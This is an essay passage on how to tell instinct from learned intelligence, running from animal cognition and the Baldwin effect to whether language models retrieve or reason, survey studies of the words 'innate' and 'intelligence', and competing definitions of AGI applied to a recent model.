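Morgan's best-known example was his fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to look out through the railings at various places, once happened to lift the latch with his head, and became quicker at it over the following weeks. A visitor who saw only the finished performance would have wrongly thought that Tony understood latches. Watching it more carefully would not have shown the visitor how Tony had acquired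 the skill.

Work on bees gives reasons to take the canon seriously. In some experiments, bees seemed to learn an abstract rule, such as choosing the larger of two shapes. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* reports that bees did learn such a rule, but after long training they changed to a simpler strategy of repeating a choice that had paid off and switching after one that hadn't, so the same bees could succeed in two different ways. Giurfa (2012) argues in *Social Learning in Insects* that researchers should ask how insects achieve their feats, since the feats are no longer in doubt.

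The canon leaves open the possibility that animals reason. In a later edition, Morgan added that it allows the higher explanation for a particular act if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability. He did not defend the canon by saying that simple explanations are more likely to be true. He pointed out that the simplest explanation of a dog's clever behavior is often that the dog thinks as a person does.

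Without that qualification, the canon leads to the opposite error of denying animals abilities they have, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". A researcher can nearly always imagine some chain of associations that would produce a given result, especially after seeing it. If that possibility were enough to dismiss the result, no experiment could count in an animal's favour. The supposedly lower explanation should have to predict something, such as that the animal will fail when the familiar cue is missing.

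An explanation that seems to credit an animal with less may not be simpler. After a simulated predator attack, bees respond more cautiously to an ambiguous signal. Some researchers describe this as something like pessimism, while others prefer to say that the bees' motivation has changed. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* objects that motivation is also a mental state that nobody can observe directly, so both explanations rely on one.

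It seems best to treat the canon as advice about which control to run next. For Betty's case, Rutz and colleagues suggest giving a crow wire in a task where bending it would not help. If the crow bends it anyway, she is probably following a routine, while leaving it straight would support the idea that she bends wire because she needs a hook. Researchers could have run this experiment in 2002, and they would have learned more from it than from arguing over which explanation to assume.

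### What more experiments on the crow could settle

Further research could answer most of the open questions about tool bending. Biologists could rear crows without pliable plants and see whether they bend the first ones they get. They could let some of these birds watch an experienced crow and keep others apart. They could then change the task so that it needs a straight tool, or one bent the other way. These tests would show which experiences affect the behaviour and how far a bird can adjust it.

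Suppose experiments showed that every crow inherits a tendency to flex sticks, that practice makes the flexing effective, and that an experienced bird bends a tool only when the job requires it. Biologists who accepted all of this would make the same prediction about what the next bird will do with a piece of wire. They could still disagree about whether to call the behavior "instinct" or "intelligence", because both words have vagueness of combination, and testing another hundred crows would not settle the disagreement.

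## Experiments on inherited and learned behaviour in machines

Experiments on machines should be better than experiments on animals at showing where a behaviour came from. An engineer can copy a network exactly, stop it from learning, or train it again with some of the data left out, while a biologist can't rear the same crow twice. The results are harder to relate to instinct, because a machine has no birth, genes or species.

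Most accounts of instinct rely on some of four criteria: the behaviour is unlearned, fixed, shared by all members of a kind, and performed without foresight. The table applies these criteria to a thermostat, a chess program with hand-written rules, a network with fixed weights that was trained to name the animal in a photograph, and a language model that adapts to examples in its context.

| Mark | Thermostat | Hand-written chess program | Image network with frozen weights | Language model adapting in context |
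|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned by the individual | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the individual is | Not true of what it gets from the context, unclear for the rest |
| Fixed | Yes | The rules are, the moves vary | Yes | The weights are, the behaviour is not |
| Shared by all of its kind | Yes | Yes, among copies | Among copies, but not always among networks trained separately | The ability is, what each copy picks up is not |
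| Performed without foresight | Yes | No, if calculating consequences is foresight | Yes | Disputed |

The thermostat has all four marks, yet hardly anyone says that it turns the heating on by instinct. The marks are therefore not enough for a minimal definition of instinct. Adding that only animals have instincts would rule out every machine, whatever it did. Requiring organised behaviour with several steps would exclude the thermostat but leave the question open for other machines.

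The chess program never learned to play, but it works out what could happen several moves ahead before it chooses. In animals, unlearned behaviour usually also lacks foresight. On James's definition, calculating ahead would stop the program's play from being instinctive, unless foresight requires an expectation of the kind he attributed to the hen.

Whether a machine is "fixed" has a clear answer only when the word refers to its behaviour. Any program that uses no randomness gives the same output whenever its entire input is the same, even Block's look-up table, which converses flexibly, so a better test is whether the machine changes what it does when circumstances call for it. Huber's caterpillar failed to do this when he moved it to a finished hammock.

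Shared behaviour is much weaker evidence of instinct in copies of a network than in animals. If animals with different histories all behave the same way, that is some reason to think they did not learn the behaviour. But copies of a network have the same history, so they will share even an odd habit that came from one mislabelled photograph. To get comparable evidence, a researcher would have to train many networks on different data and see which behaviours they shared.

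### Where a model's life begins

Whether a language model learned what it knows depends on what counts as the individual. Suppose a developer pretrains a model and then releases it, and a million people start conversations with it. If the individual is the model, it learned French during pretraining, but if each running copy is an individual, every copy could speak French from the start without having learned it. On the second description, which also fits the events, pretraining looks more like the evolution that produced the turtle's crawl.

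In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice reared by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also notes that "lifetime" and "experience" are not well defined for an artificial network.

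Evolution, like learning, extracts regularities from the world, but over generations. Animals are therefore shaped by an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning within a lifetime. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do in animals. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for the usual training with labelled examples as "supervised learning".

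The deer mice are his best evidence, because fostering shows that the difference between the species does not come from the mother's care after birth. Early competence is weaker evidence, because it can come partly from experience in the egg, as it did in Gottlieb's ducklings. It is also hard to establish that *most* behaviour is innate, because the count depends on how an observer divides behaviour up, as it did when psychologists counted instincts.

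Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, also compares pretraining to evolution, but cautiously. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which he attributes to evolution rather than trial and error. He said developers don't know how to run evolution, so they train networks to imitate text from the internet. He called this "crappy evolution" and described the results as ghosts, not animals.

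Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general procedures, including those behind in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". His comparison of pretraining with evolution works better for the procedures than for the facts.

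In the same interview, Karpathy also compared what a model retains from training to a person's hazy memory of something they read a year ago, and the text in the model's context to working memory. People form memories of what they read during their own lives, so this comparison fits the other interpretation, in which pretraining is part of the model's life.

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He denies that pretraining is experience. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, and that such examples are never available during normal life. For him, learning means acting, seeing what happens and changing as a result. He thinks intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't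 influence the world.

Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. He also argued that a model trained with rewards for correct answers has the goal of answering correctly. Sutton accepted that a system could have such a goal in mathematics, but denied that this would carry over to the physical world, where a system has to find out the consequences of its actions.

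Sutton's claim about animals can also be disputed, because the untrained bumblebees that opened the two-tab box had learned from a trained bee. He said that supervised learning, meaning learning from examples of the correct action, does not occur in nature, and that "squirrels don't go to school". Sutton could reply that the bees still had to push the tabs and find out what happened. He accepts that people learn some skills by imitation, but regards this as a small addition to trial and error.

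Pretraining partly resembles learning and partly inheritance. It resembles learning because it adjusts a single network in response to its own errors, whereas natural selection does not adjust individuals and works through some leaving more offspring than others. It resembles inheritance because it is finished before a copy begins its first conversation, and every copy receives the result. People who want to know how the ability arose may prefer the comparison with learning, and those interested in what a copy brings to a new task may prefer the comparison with inheritance. Anyone who uses Chollet's formula can largely avoid choosing between them.

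### Learned settings that become inherited

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and Lloyd Morgan each proposed that learning could guide evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learn. An animal that learns something useful leaves more descendants, and selection may then favour descendants that need to learn less of it. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested this idea, known as the Baldwin effect, in a very simple simulation.

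Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene marked 1 makes the connection, a gene marked 0 leaves it out, and a gene marked ? lets the organism switch the connection on or off during its life. Only one arrangement of connections benefits the organism. If that arrangement has all 20 connections, an organism with even one 0 can never reach it.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, replicated the simulation and gives its settings. Each generation has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switch settings and stops if it finds the good network. If it succeeds on guess *g*, its fitness is

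1 + 19 × (1,000 − *g*) / 1,000

An organism that succeeds on the 200th guess has a fitness of 16.2, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An organism born with all 20 connections has the maximum fitness of 20. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child combines genes from two of them. The child inherits any ? as a ?, without the setting its parent found.

Without learning, evolution has to find one combination of 20 genes among about a million (2²⁰), and an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Learning gives near misses an advantage. An organism with ten correct genes and ten set by learning has only 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 random guesses. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

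*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that with learning, the 0s disappear by about the twentieth generation. About 55% of the genes are then 1s and 45% are ?s. Inherited connections have replaced some of the learning, but selection to replace the rest is weak, because an organism with two switches left to learn needs only four guesses on average, which lowers its fitness by about 0.4% of the maximum.

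In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) objected that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To see whether the learned network would become fully innate, they continued the simulation until every organism had the same genes. All 20 connections became inherited in about 17% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. The researchers estimated the chance of this without learning at about one in 11 million. Giving organisms many more guesses made the fully inherited network less likely, because being born with the answer was then hardly better than learning it.

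In a run that ends this way, the last organisms are born with a network that their ancestors had to learn. An observer who saw only the finished network could not tell which organisms had learned it, because it is the same in both groups. In the more common mixed population, a typical organism inherits about 11 connections and learns about 9, so whether its network counts as innate is a matter of degree.

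Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows that learning can make it easier for instincts to evolve, but not how often this happened in real animals. Its organisms guess at random, recognise the right answer at once and have one gene for each connection. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the effect would matter little if evolution could reach the same result by small improvements without learning. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), which tests the effect in chess-playing programs, cites earlier work showing that learning can also slow evolution, depending on how stable the environment is.

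More recent work combines evolution and learning in larger networks. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes using simulated evolution to choose a network's starting state and ordinary training to adjust it afterwards. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) assigns some layers to evolution and others to learning within a lifetime. It cautions that such a division does not itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect. The designer chose what would be inherited, so the division does not show a learned behaviour becoming innate.

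Machines can also inherit what their predecessors learned. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) compared three kinds of evolutionary algorithm, which search for good solutions by varying and selecting candidates. The Darwinian kind used no learning. In the Baldwinian kind, learning affected which candidates survived, and in the Lamarckian kind, offspring also inherited the learned improvements. Both kinds that used learning consistently did better than the Darwinian kind. Biologists have found very little Lamarckian inheritance in genes, but developers rely on it whenever they copy a trained network.

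### Abilities built into the wiring

Networks can also have useful abilities before their weights are trained. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for architectures, or arrangements of neurons and connections, that could do a task without trained weights. They tested each candidate with different randomly chosen weight values, giving all its connections the same value each time. The search found small networks that could do several control tasks. Another network recognised handwritten digits much more often than the 10% expected from guessing. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), a follow-up, reports an accuracy of about 92% for this network.

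The individual network had learned nothing. Its ability came from the search, which had tried many architectures on the task and kept the better ones, so information about the task entered through the wiring. This fits Lorenz's definition of innateness if the search takes the place of natural selection.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* describes a method that gives each connection in a standard network its own random weight and never changes it. Training instead scores the connections and keeps only the best, which leaves a smaller network that can do the task. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) also keeps random weights fixed, but evolves the neurons. A network whose weights never change may therefore still have adapted to its task.

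Animals must inherit their brains indirectly, because the genome is too small to list all the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. Zador estimates that specifying where each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections goes would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times as much. Genes must instead encode rules for wiring the brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favours general rules, which are more likely to work for new tasks.

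Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small network as the genome. Given labels for two neurons in a larger network, it produced the weight of the connection between them. They then trained the larger network on a task and adjusted the small one to reproduce the trained weights more closely. A layer that joins 784 pixels to 800 neurons has 627,200 weights, so a genome of 2,000 numbers would be over 300 times smaller.

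Shuvaev and colleagues compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude into short descriptions that served as artificial genomes. Networks built from these descriptions could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further learning. The compression also helped networks learn new tasks on complex problems, though not on simple ones. So a short description can encode much of the skill that a network would otherwise have to learn. But the artificial genome copied the results of the parent network's training, which real genes can't do, so the experiment doesn't show how natural selection would find such a description.

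Each copy of a language model gets all the weights, including whatever particular facts and phrases they hold, so copying involves no bottleneck of this kind. If Zador is right about why short genomes favour general rules, this is one reason to expect a model to keep more specific answers from its training than an animal inherits from evolution.

### Retrieval and adaptation

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model retrieved a pattern from training or adapted to the problem in front of it. Researchers can find out by designing tests in which retrieval and adaptation would give different answers. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) did this in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, using small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

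One task used images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled characters and then asked for the label of another image, which matched one of them. The network could copy the label from the prompt or use the one it had stored in its weights during training. The researchers varied how often the true labels changed and how often the prompt was accurate. They then tested the networks with prompts that contradicted the current training labels, and calculated

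preference for the prompt = error against the stored answer / (error against the prompt's answer + error against the stored answer)

A network whose error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the stored answer scores 0.9, so it relies mostly on the prompt.

The networks relied on the prompt when labels kept changing and prompts were reliable, but usually relied on their weights when labels stayed the same. Ku and colleagues compare reliance on the prompt to the water flea's response to predators. A flexible response is useful if conditions vary and there is a reliable cue, but a built-in one may be enough if conditions never change.

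The balance also shifted during training. With stable labels, networks first used the prompt and later stored the answers in their weights, somewhat as inherited connections replaced learned ones in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. In a different task, estimating a wave from ten points, networks sometimes relied on their weights first and learned to use the points later. Ku and colleagues think that whichever method is easier to acquire comes first.

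The comparison with evolution had one exception. Networks kept using prompts that were always right, even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may require very little of a network, or that storing so many labels may be too hard. These networks had only four layers, so the results don't show how a large language model divides its work. Copying a label is also a very simple kind of adaptation, though estimating a wave requires more.

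In large models, "in-context learning" can be partly retrieval. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. A model that sees film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" may simply recognise the task. If the labels are random, only recognition can help it. If arbitrary symbols replace the two words, the model has to work out from the examples what each symbol stands for.

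The models could do fairly well through recognition alone, and neither greater size nor more examples improved this. Larger models could also learn the new pairings, and they got better at it with more examples. The models tested were GPT-3 and others of its period, so the results don't measure what current models can do. The distinction between recognition and learning still applies to any model that seems to learn from a prompt.

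Another method is to alter a familiar problem. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 tasks with unusual rules, such as arithmetic in base 9. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 38 is 63, but in base 9 it is 64, because a column carries when it reaches nine. A model that only repeated familiar sums would get this wrong. The models had some success with the altered tasks but consistently did worse than on the usual versions.

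A person who has always used base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't add. Smaller changes to a problem give clearer evidence. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' accuracy fell. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Someone who understands how to solve such a problem should be able to ignore the extra clause, though irrelevant details sometimes mislead people too.

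Success on an altered problem is evidence against pure retrieval only if the altered version wasn't in the training data. Once researchers publish their problems, later models may train on them. A higher score from a newer model could therefore come from better reasoning, from having seen the test, or from both. Researchers can reduce this doubt by writing new variations for each test.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found signs of both retrieval and reasoning in a single task. Models wrote out their steps while decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that followed the rule perfectly would do equally well on any message, but GPT-4's accuracy varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded text was. Models also did unusually well with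 a shift of 13, which is common on the internet.

Those results suggest that the models drew on patterns from training. But they also made more mistakes when decoding a letter required more steps, as one would expect if they were working through the steps and sometimes making errors, rather than looking up stored answers. The researchers concluded that the models used both memorisation and an error-prone form of reasoning. McCoy and colleagues later found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did much better than earlier models on uncommon versions of such tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

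The claims that a system "only retrieves" and that it "reasons" can both be partly true, even of a single answer. A person multiplying 47 by 86 on paper remembers that 7 × 6 is 42 and works out where to put the digits. If she has memorised one product wrongly, she will make the same mistake in every calculation that uses it, however well she understands multiplication.

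## Surveys of how people and experts use the words

Whether to call a model intelligent depends partly on how much of its answer it retrieved and partly on how people use the word. Arguments about definitions mostly rely on guesses about usage. For example, philosophers assume that nobody would call the belief that water is wet innate, but they rarely ask people. Surveys can check such guesses by showing which features of a case lead people to apply a word, and how much they agree.

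A survey of how people use a word cannot show whether the word refers to anything real. A survey in 1700 would probably have found that most English speakers counted whales as fish, but it would not have shown what kind of animal whales are. Sternberg (2012) makes the same point in *The Concept of intelligence*, where he says that everyone has some conception of intelligence but no one knows for certain what it is.

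### Birdsong and the word "innate"

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, tested what people with no training in biology mean by "innate". They suspected that the word expresses a belief that every animal has a hidden inner nature that makes it the kind of animal it is. People in many cultures seem to think this way from an early age. Adults, for example, expect that a cow raised by pigs would moo. Griffiths and his colleagues predicted that people would attribute a trait to this inner nature, and so call it innate, if the trait was fixed, typical of the species and useful to the animal.

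Samuels (2016), in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, describes the experiments. Each participant read about a real bird and learned three things about the male's song: whether it depended on the songs he heard when young, whether all males sang the same one, and whether it had a function. The researchers varied the three answers independently, which gave eight descriptions. In one, the male Alder Flycatcher's song did not depend on what he heard when young and it attracted mates, but different males sang different songs. Participants then rated the statement "The song of the male Alder Flycatcher is innate" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

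People gave higher ratings to songs that were fixed and to songs that were typical, and fixity mattered more. Fixity raised the rating by about the same amount whether or not the song was typical. Function had little effect, and no significant effect in the two experiments where each person read only one description.

In a 2011 follow-up, Stefan Linquist and colleagues asked people whether the song was "in its DNA" instead of whether it was innate. The three features accounted for 46% of the variation in ratings, compared with 16% for "innate", and function predicted the ratings better than typicality did. They suggested that "innate" is a slightly old-fashioned word and that "in its DNA" expresses the same underlying belief more directly. Samuels suspects that people have a separate, half-scientific idea of DNA, which they associate with natural selection and therefore with usefulness. On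 either explanation, the wording affected which facts people treated as relevant, even though the two phrases seem to mean much the same thing.

Griffiths and colleagues thought their results supported the common criticism that the concept of innateness leads people to infer one property from another without evidence. For example, someone might learn that all males sing the same song, conclude that the song is innate, and then infer that it would develop in any environment. Samuels replies that the experiments tested only the first inference. To test the second, researchers would have to tell people that a song is innate and ask what else they expect of it.

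Samuels also points out that scientists identify minerals by several separate marks, and nobody wants to abolish the concept. This comparison is less convincing. Geologists generally require a mineral to have all the marks, so anyone told that something is a mineral can infer each of them. The birdsong participants, however, gave a song some credit for each mark it had, even when it lacked another.

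### One case or two side by side

Knobe and Samuels (2013), in *Thinking like a scientist*, asked whether people's judgements of innateness depend on whether a trait is learned. Cognitive scientists take it as obvious that a learned trait is not innate. In the birdsong descriptions, a fixed song was also one that the bird had not learned from others, so those experiments could not separate the effect of being fixed from the effect of being unlearned.

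Knobe and Samuels separated them by describing a flycatcher that can navigate by the sun only after about four hours in sunlight, which virtually every flycatcher gets. One group of students read that the bird needs this time to learn how the sun's position relates to the time of day, and another read that it needs the light to activate a region of its brain. The average innateness ratings were 4.7 for learning and 5.1 for activation. The difference wasn't significant, but a study of 60 students could easily miss a real difference of that size. The students who read about learning still leaned towards calling the ability innate, so they might be less sure than philosophers that the belief about water isn't innate.

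Moral judgements had a larger effect. In one version of a story, a baby with a rare genetic condition will develop unusual mental powers if it drinks its mother's milk and will otherwise be normal. In the other, the milk causes a severe mental disability. People rated the powers 4.7 and the disability 3.3, although genes and milk played the same part in both.

Knobe and Samuels used an unnamed "Trait X" to rule out the possibility that people simply think abilities are more often innate than disabilities. They described it as a trait that nearly everyone develops because of their genes and how their parents treat them. Its average innateness rating was 4.6 when decent treatment brought it out in the description and 2.7 when bad treatment did, though only 20 students took part.

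The researchers then repeated all three comparisons online with 6,549 people, 1,506 of whom said they worked in research. Some participants saw only one version of each story. Others saw both, with the differing words underlined, and had to say whether the difference was relevant. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the first version named in each row.

| Comparison | Non-researchers, one version | Researchers, one version | Non-researchers, both versions | Researchers, both versions |
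|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability over disability | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Decent over bad treatment | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brain activation over learning | 0.47 | −0.12 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Researchers who saw a single version let the moral difference affect their answers and ignored the difference between learning and activation. When shown both versions, researchers and people with no research training mostly based their answers on the difference between learning and activation rather than the moral difference. Knobe and Samuels conclude that scientists use the everyday concept of innateness, not a separate technical one, but correct its results when they notice that an irrelevant consideration has influenced them. Underlining the difference between the versions may have hinted that it ought to matter, but that would not explain why the moral difference then mattered less.

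The researchers included 557 people who gave their field as "other". Many of them may never use the word "innate" in their work, so the averages could hide a more technical usage among psychologists or biologists. Samuels says that learning had little influence on either group when they saw one version. This is true of the researchers but less true of the other group, whose difference of 0.47 is not far below the moral effects.

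People also disagreed a great deal. The standard deviations were between 2.08 and 2.39, whereas random choices among seven numbers would give a standard deviation of 2. The answers must therefore have been more concentrated at the ends of the scale than random choices would be. Many people had definite but conflicting opinions, so an average rating near the middle does not mean that most were unsure.

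Knobe has since proposed that ideas about what is normal affect whether people regard a trait as innate. The proposal appears in the abstract of his January 2026 lecture, which Bauer (2026) posted in *Talk*. People may see bad treatment as abnormal even in a story where every parent sometimes behaves badly. If so, they may attribute Trait X to interference with a child's development rather than to the child's own nature.

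### What additive ratings show about vagueness

"Innate" seems to have vagueness of combination, with no rule for how many of its criteria are enough. Additive ratings, in which each criterion raises the rating on its own, fit this better than they fit a strict definition. If "innate" meant only "fixed", typicality would make no difference to the ratings. If it meant "fixed and typical", fixity would raise the rating only for songs that were also typical.

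But vagueness of combination does not require ratings to be additive. Suppose a third of speakers call a trait innate if it has any one of three features, a third require two and a third require all three. Each additional feature then leads another third of speakers to call the trait innate, so the effects are additive. If instead 10% of speakers require one feature, 80% require two and 10% require all three, the effects are not additive, because the first feature adds 10% of speakers and the second adds 80%.

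Additive averages can also arise when each person has a sharp definition with a single criterion. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 use "innate" to mean "fixed" and the other 40 use it to mean "typical". Then 60 will call a song innate if it is only fixed, 40 if it is only typical, and all 100 if it is both. These results are perfectly additive. To find out whether people have vague rules or different sharp ones, researchers would have to give each person many cases and look for that person's own pattern. The strong disagreement in the online study suggests that different rules may explain at least part of the result.

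All these experiments concern "innate", which also covers traits that are not instincts, such as beards.

### What people mean by an intelligent person

Robert Sternberg and his colleagues asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence. They then asked experts on intelligence and other laypeople to rate how well the behaviours described an ideally intelligent person. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) first reported the study, which was published as a journal article in 1981.

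The researchers looked for behaviours whose ratings rose and fell together. Laypeople's ratings produced three groups of behaviours: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments. The experts' ratings also produced three, which were verbal intelligence, problem solving and practical intelligence. Experts and laypeople agreed closely on most behaviours, though laypeople put somewhat more emphasis on getting on with others.

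This agreement may not extend far beyond the United States. *On Human Intelligence* describes a 1997 study in which Yang and Sternberg found five factors in Taiwanese people's conceptions of intelligence. One was general thinking ability, but others included understanding other people, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. An earlier study by Chen of Chinese conceptions found three different factors, one of them rote memory. The results may differ because the researchers used different methods or asked different groups.

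These studies are also a poor guide to machines, because participants described what distinguishes intelligent people from others. They had no reason to list abilities that nearly everyone has but a machine might lack, such as remembering last week.

Experts' definitions of intelligence changed only partly between 1921 and 1986. In 1986, Sternberg and Douglas Detterman put the questions of the 1921 symposium to a new panel, whose answers Sternberg (1986) describes as two dozen short essays by leading researchers. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human abilities*, the 1921 panel had emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to one's environment. Both remained important in 1986, but the later panel also emphasised metacognition, meaning people's knowledge and control of their own thinking.

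Sternberg and Cynthia Berg compared how often each panel mentioned various attributes of intelligence and found a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation between the panels' priorities and 1 would mean that they matched. The two panels, 65 years apart, therefore overlapped moderately. But one panel had only 14 essays and the other 24, so inviting a few different experts could have changed the figure noticeably. The agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, because later psychologists had learned the subject from earlier ones.

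### What people say about machines

There is little good evidence about whether people consider current machines intelligent. Most polls are about the effects of AI or when some future system will arrive. One exception is a January 2025 Elon University survey of 500 Americans who used language models, in which 49% said the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who said the models were a lot smarter.

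If intelligence were only a matter of degree, those users would have to call the models intelligent, just as anything taller than a tall man is tall. But a single question about being "smarter" doesn't distinguish between kinds of ability, so they may have been thinking of how much the models know, and might have answered differently about judgement or common sense.

People's answers may also depend on mistaken beliefs about how the models work. In a 2025 poll of American adults for the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, 45% thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. About two-thirds therefore described something like Block's machine. If they say that ChatGPT is not intelligent, they may mean the same thing by the word as someone who says that it is, and disagree only about how the program works.

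Researchers are divided too. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The survey predated ChatGPT, and the question was about a possible model rather than an existing one. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought that scaling up then-current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents agreed on this forecast, but they may not have meant the same thing by "AGI".

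The wording of a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked some when machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

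An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and nobody could consistently expect the second ability to arrive 69 years after the first. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that neither date is a good guide to current opinion, but the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the exact question. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two. Grace and colleagues could show both questions to the same people, as Knobe and Samuels did with their stories, and see which date those people changed.

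## One system judged by several definitions of AGI

Grace and colleagues got forecasts that differed by decades when they asked about occupations instead of tasks. The choice of definition can matter just as much when judging a machine that already exists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI said it probably marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

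GPT-6 Astra is no longer the strongest model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra five points above it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 higher still. But ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, has published a detailed study of GPT-6 Astra, and several disputes about AGI depend on that kind of learning.

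### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it works largely on its own and does better than people at more than half of the work that has economic value. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works, so Block's look-up machine would qualify if somebody could build one that did the work this well.

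GDPval, which OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations, comes closest to testing this. Expert judges compare a model's work with a professional's. AI News reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't show that the model outperformed professionals in most comparisons. The tasks were also well specified, so they tested little of the autonomy that the charter requires.

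GDPval also covers only knowledge work, which could change the verdict by itself. Suppose GPT-5.2 did outperform people at 70.9% of knowledge work but could do no physical work. If knowledge work made up 80% of all economically valuable work, the model would outperform people at about 57% of the total and would pass. If it made up 60%, the figure would be about 43% and the model would fail. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts.

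OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it launched Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does report that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra is clearly better at this than Sol, but the comparison does not show whether it is better than an office worker.

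IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test based on longer projects. This result also lacks a comparison with professionals on the same projects, so it doesn't show whether the improvement took the model past them.

### Levels instead of a single line

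In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It rates a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it can do. The levels of performance are:

- Emerging, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult;
- Competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- Expert, at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
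- Virtuoso, at least as good as the 99th percentile;
- Superhuman, better than everyone.

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system that translates must be compared with translators, not with people who speak only one language. To reach a level of AGI, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

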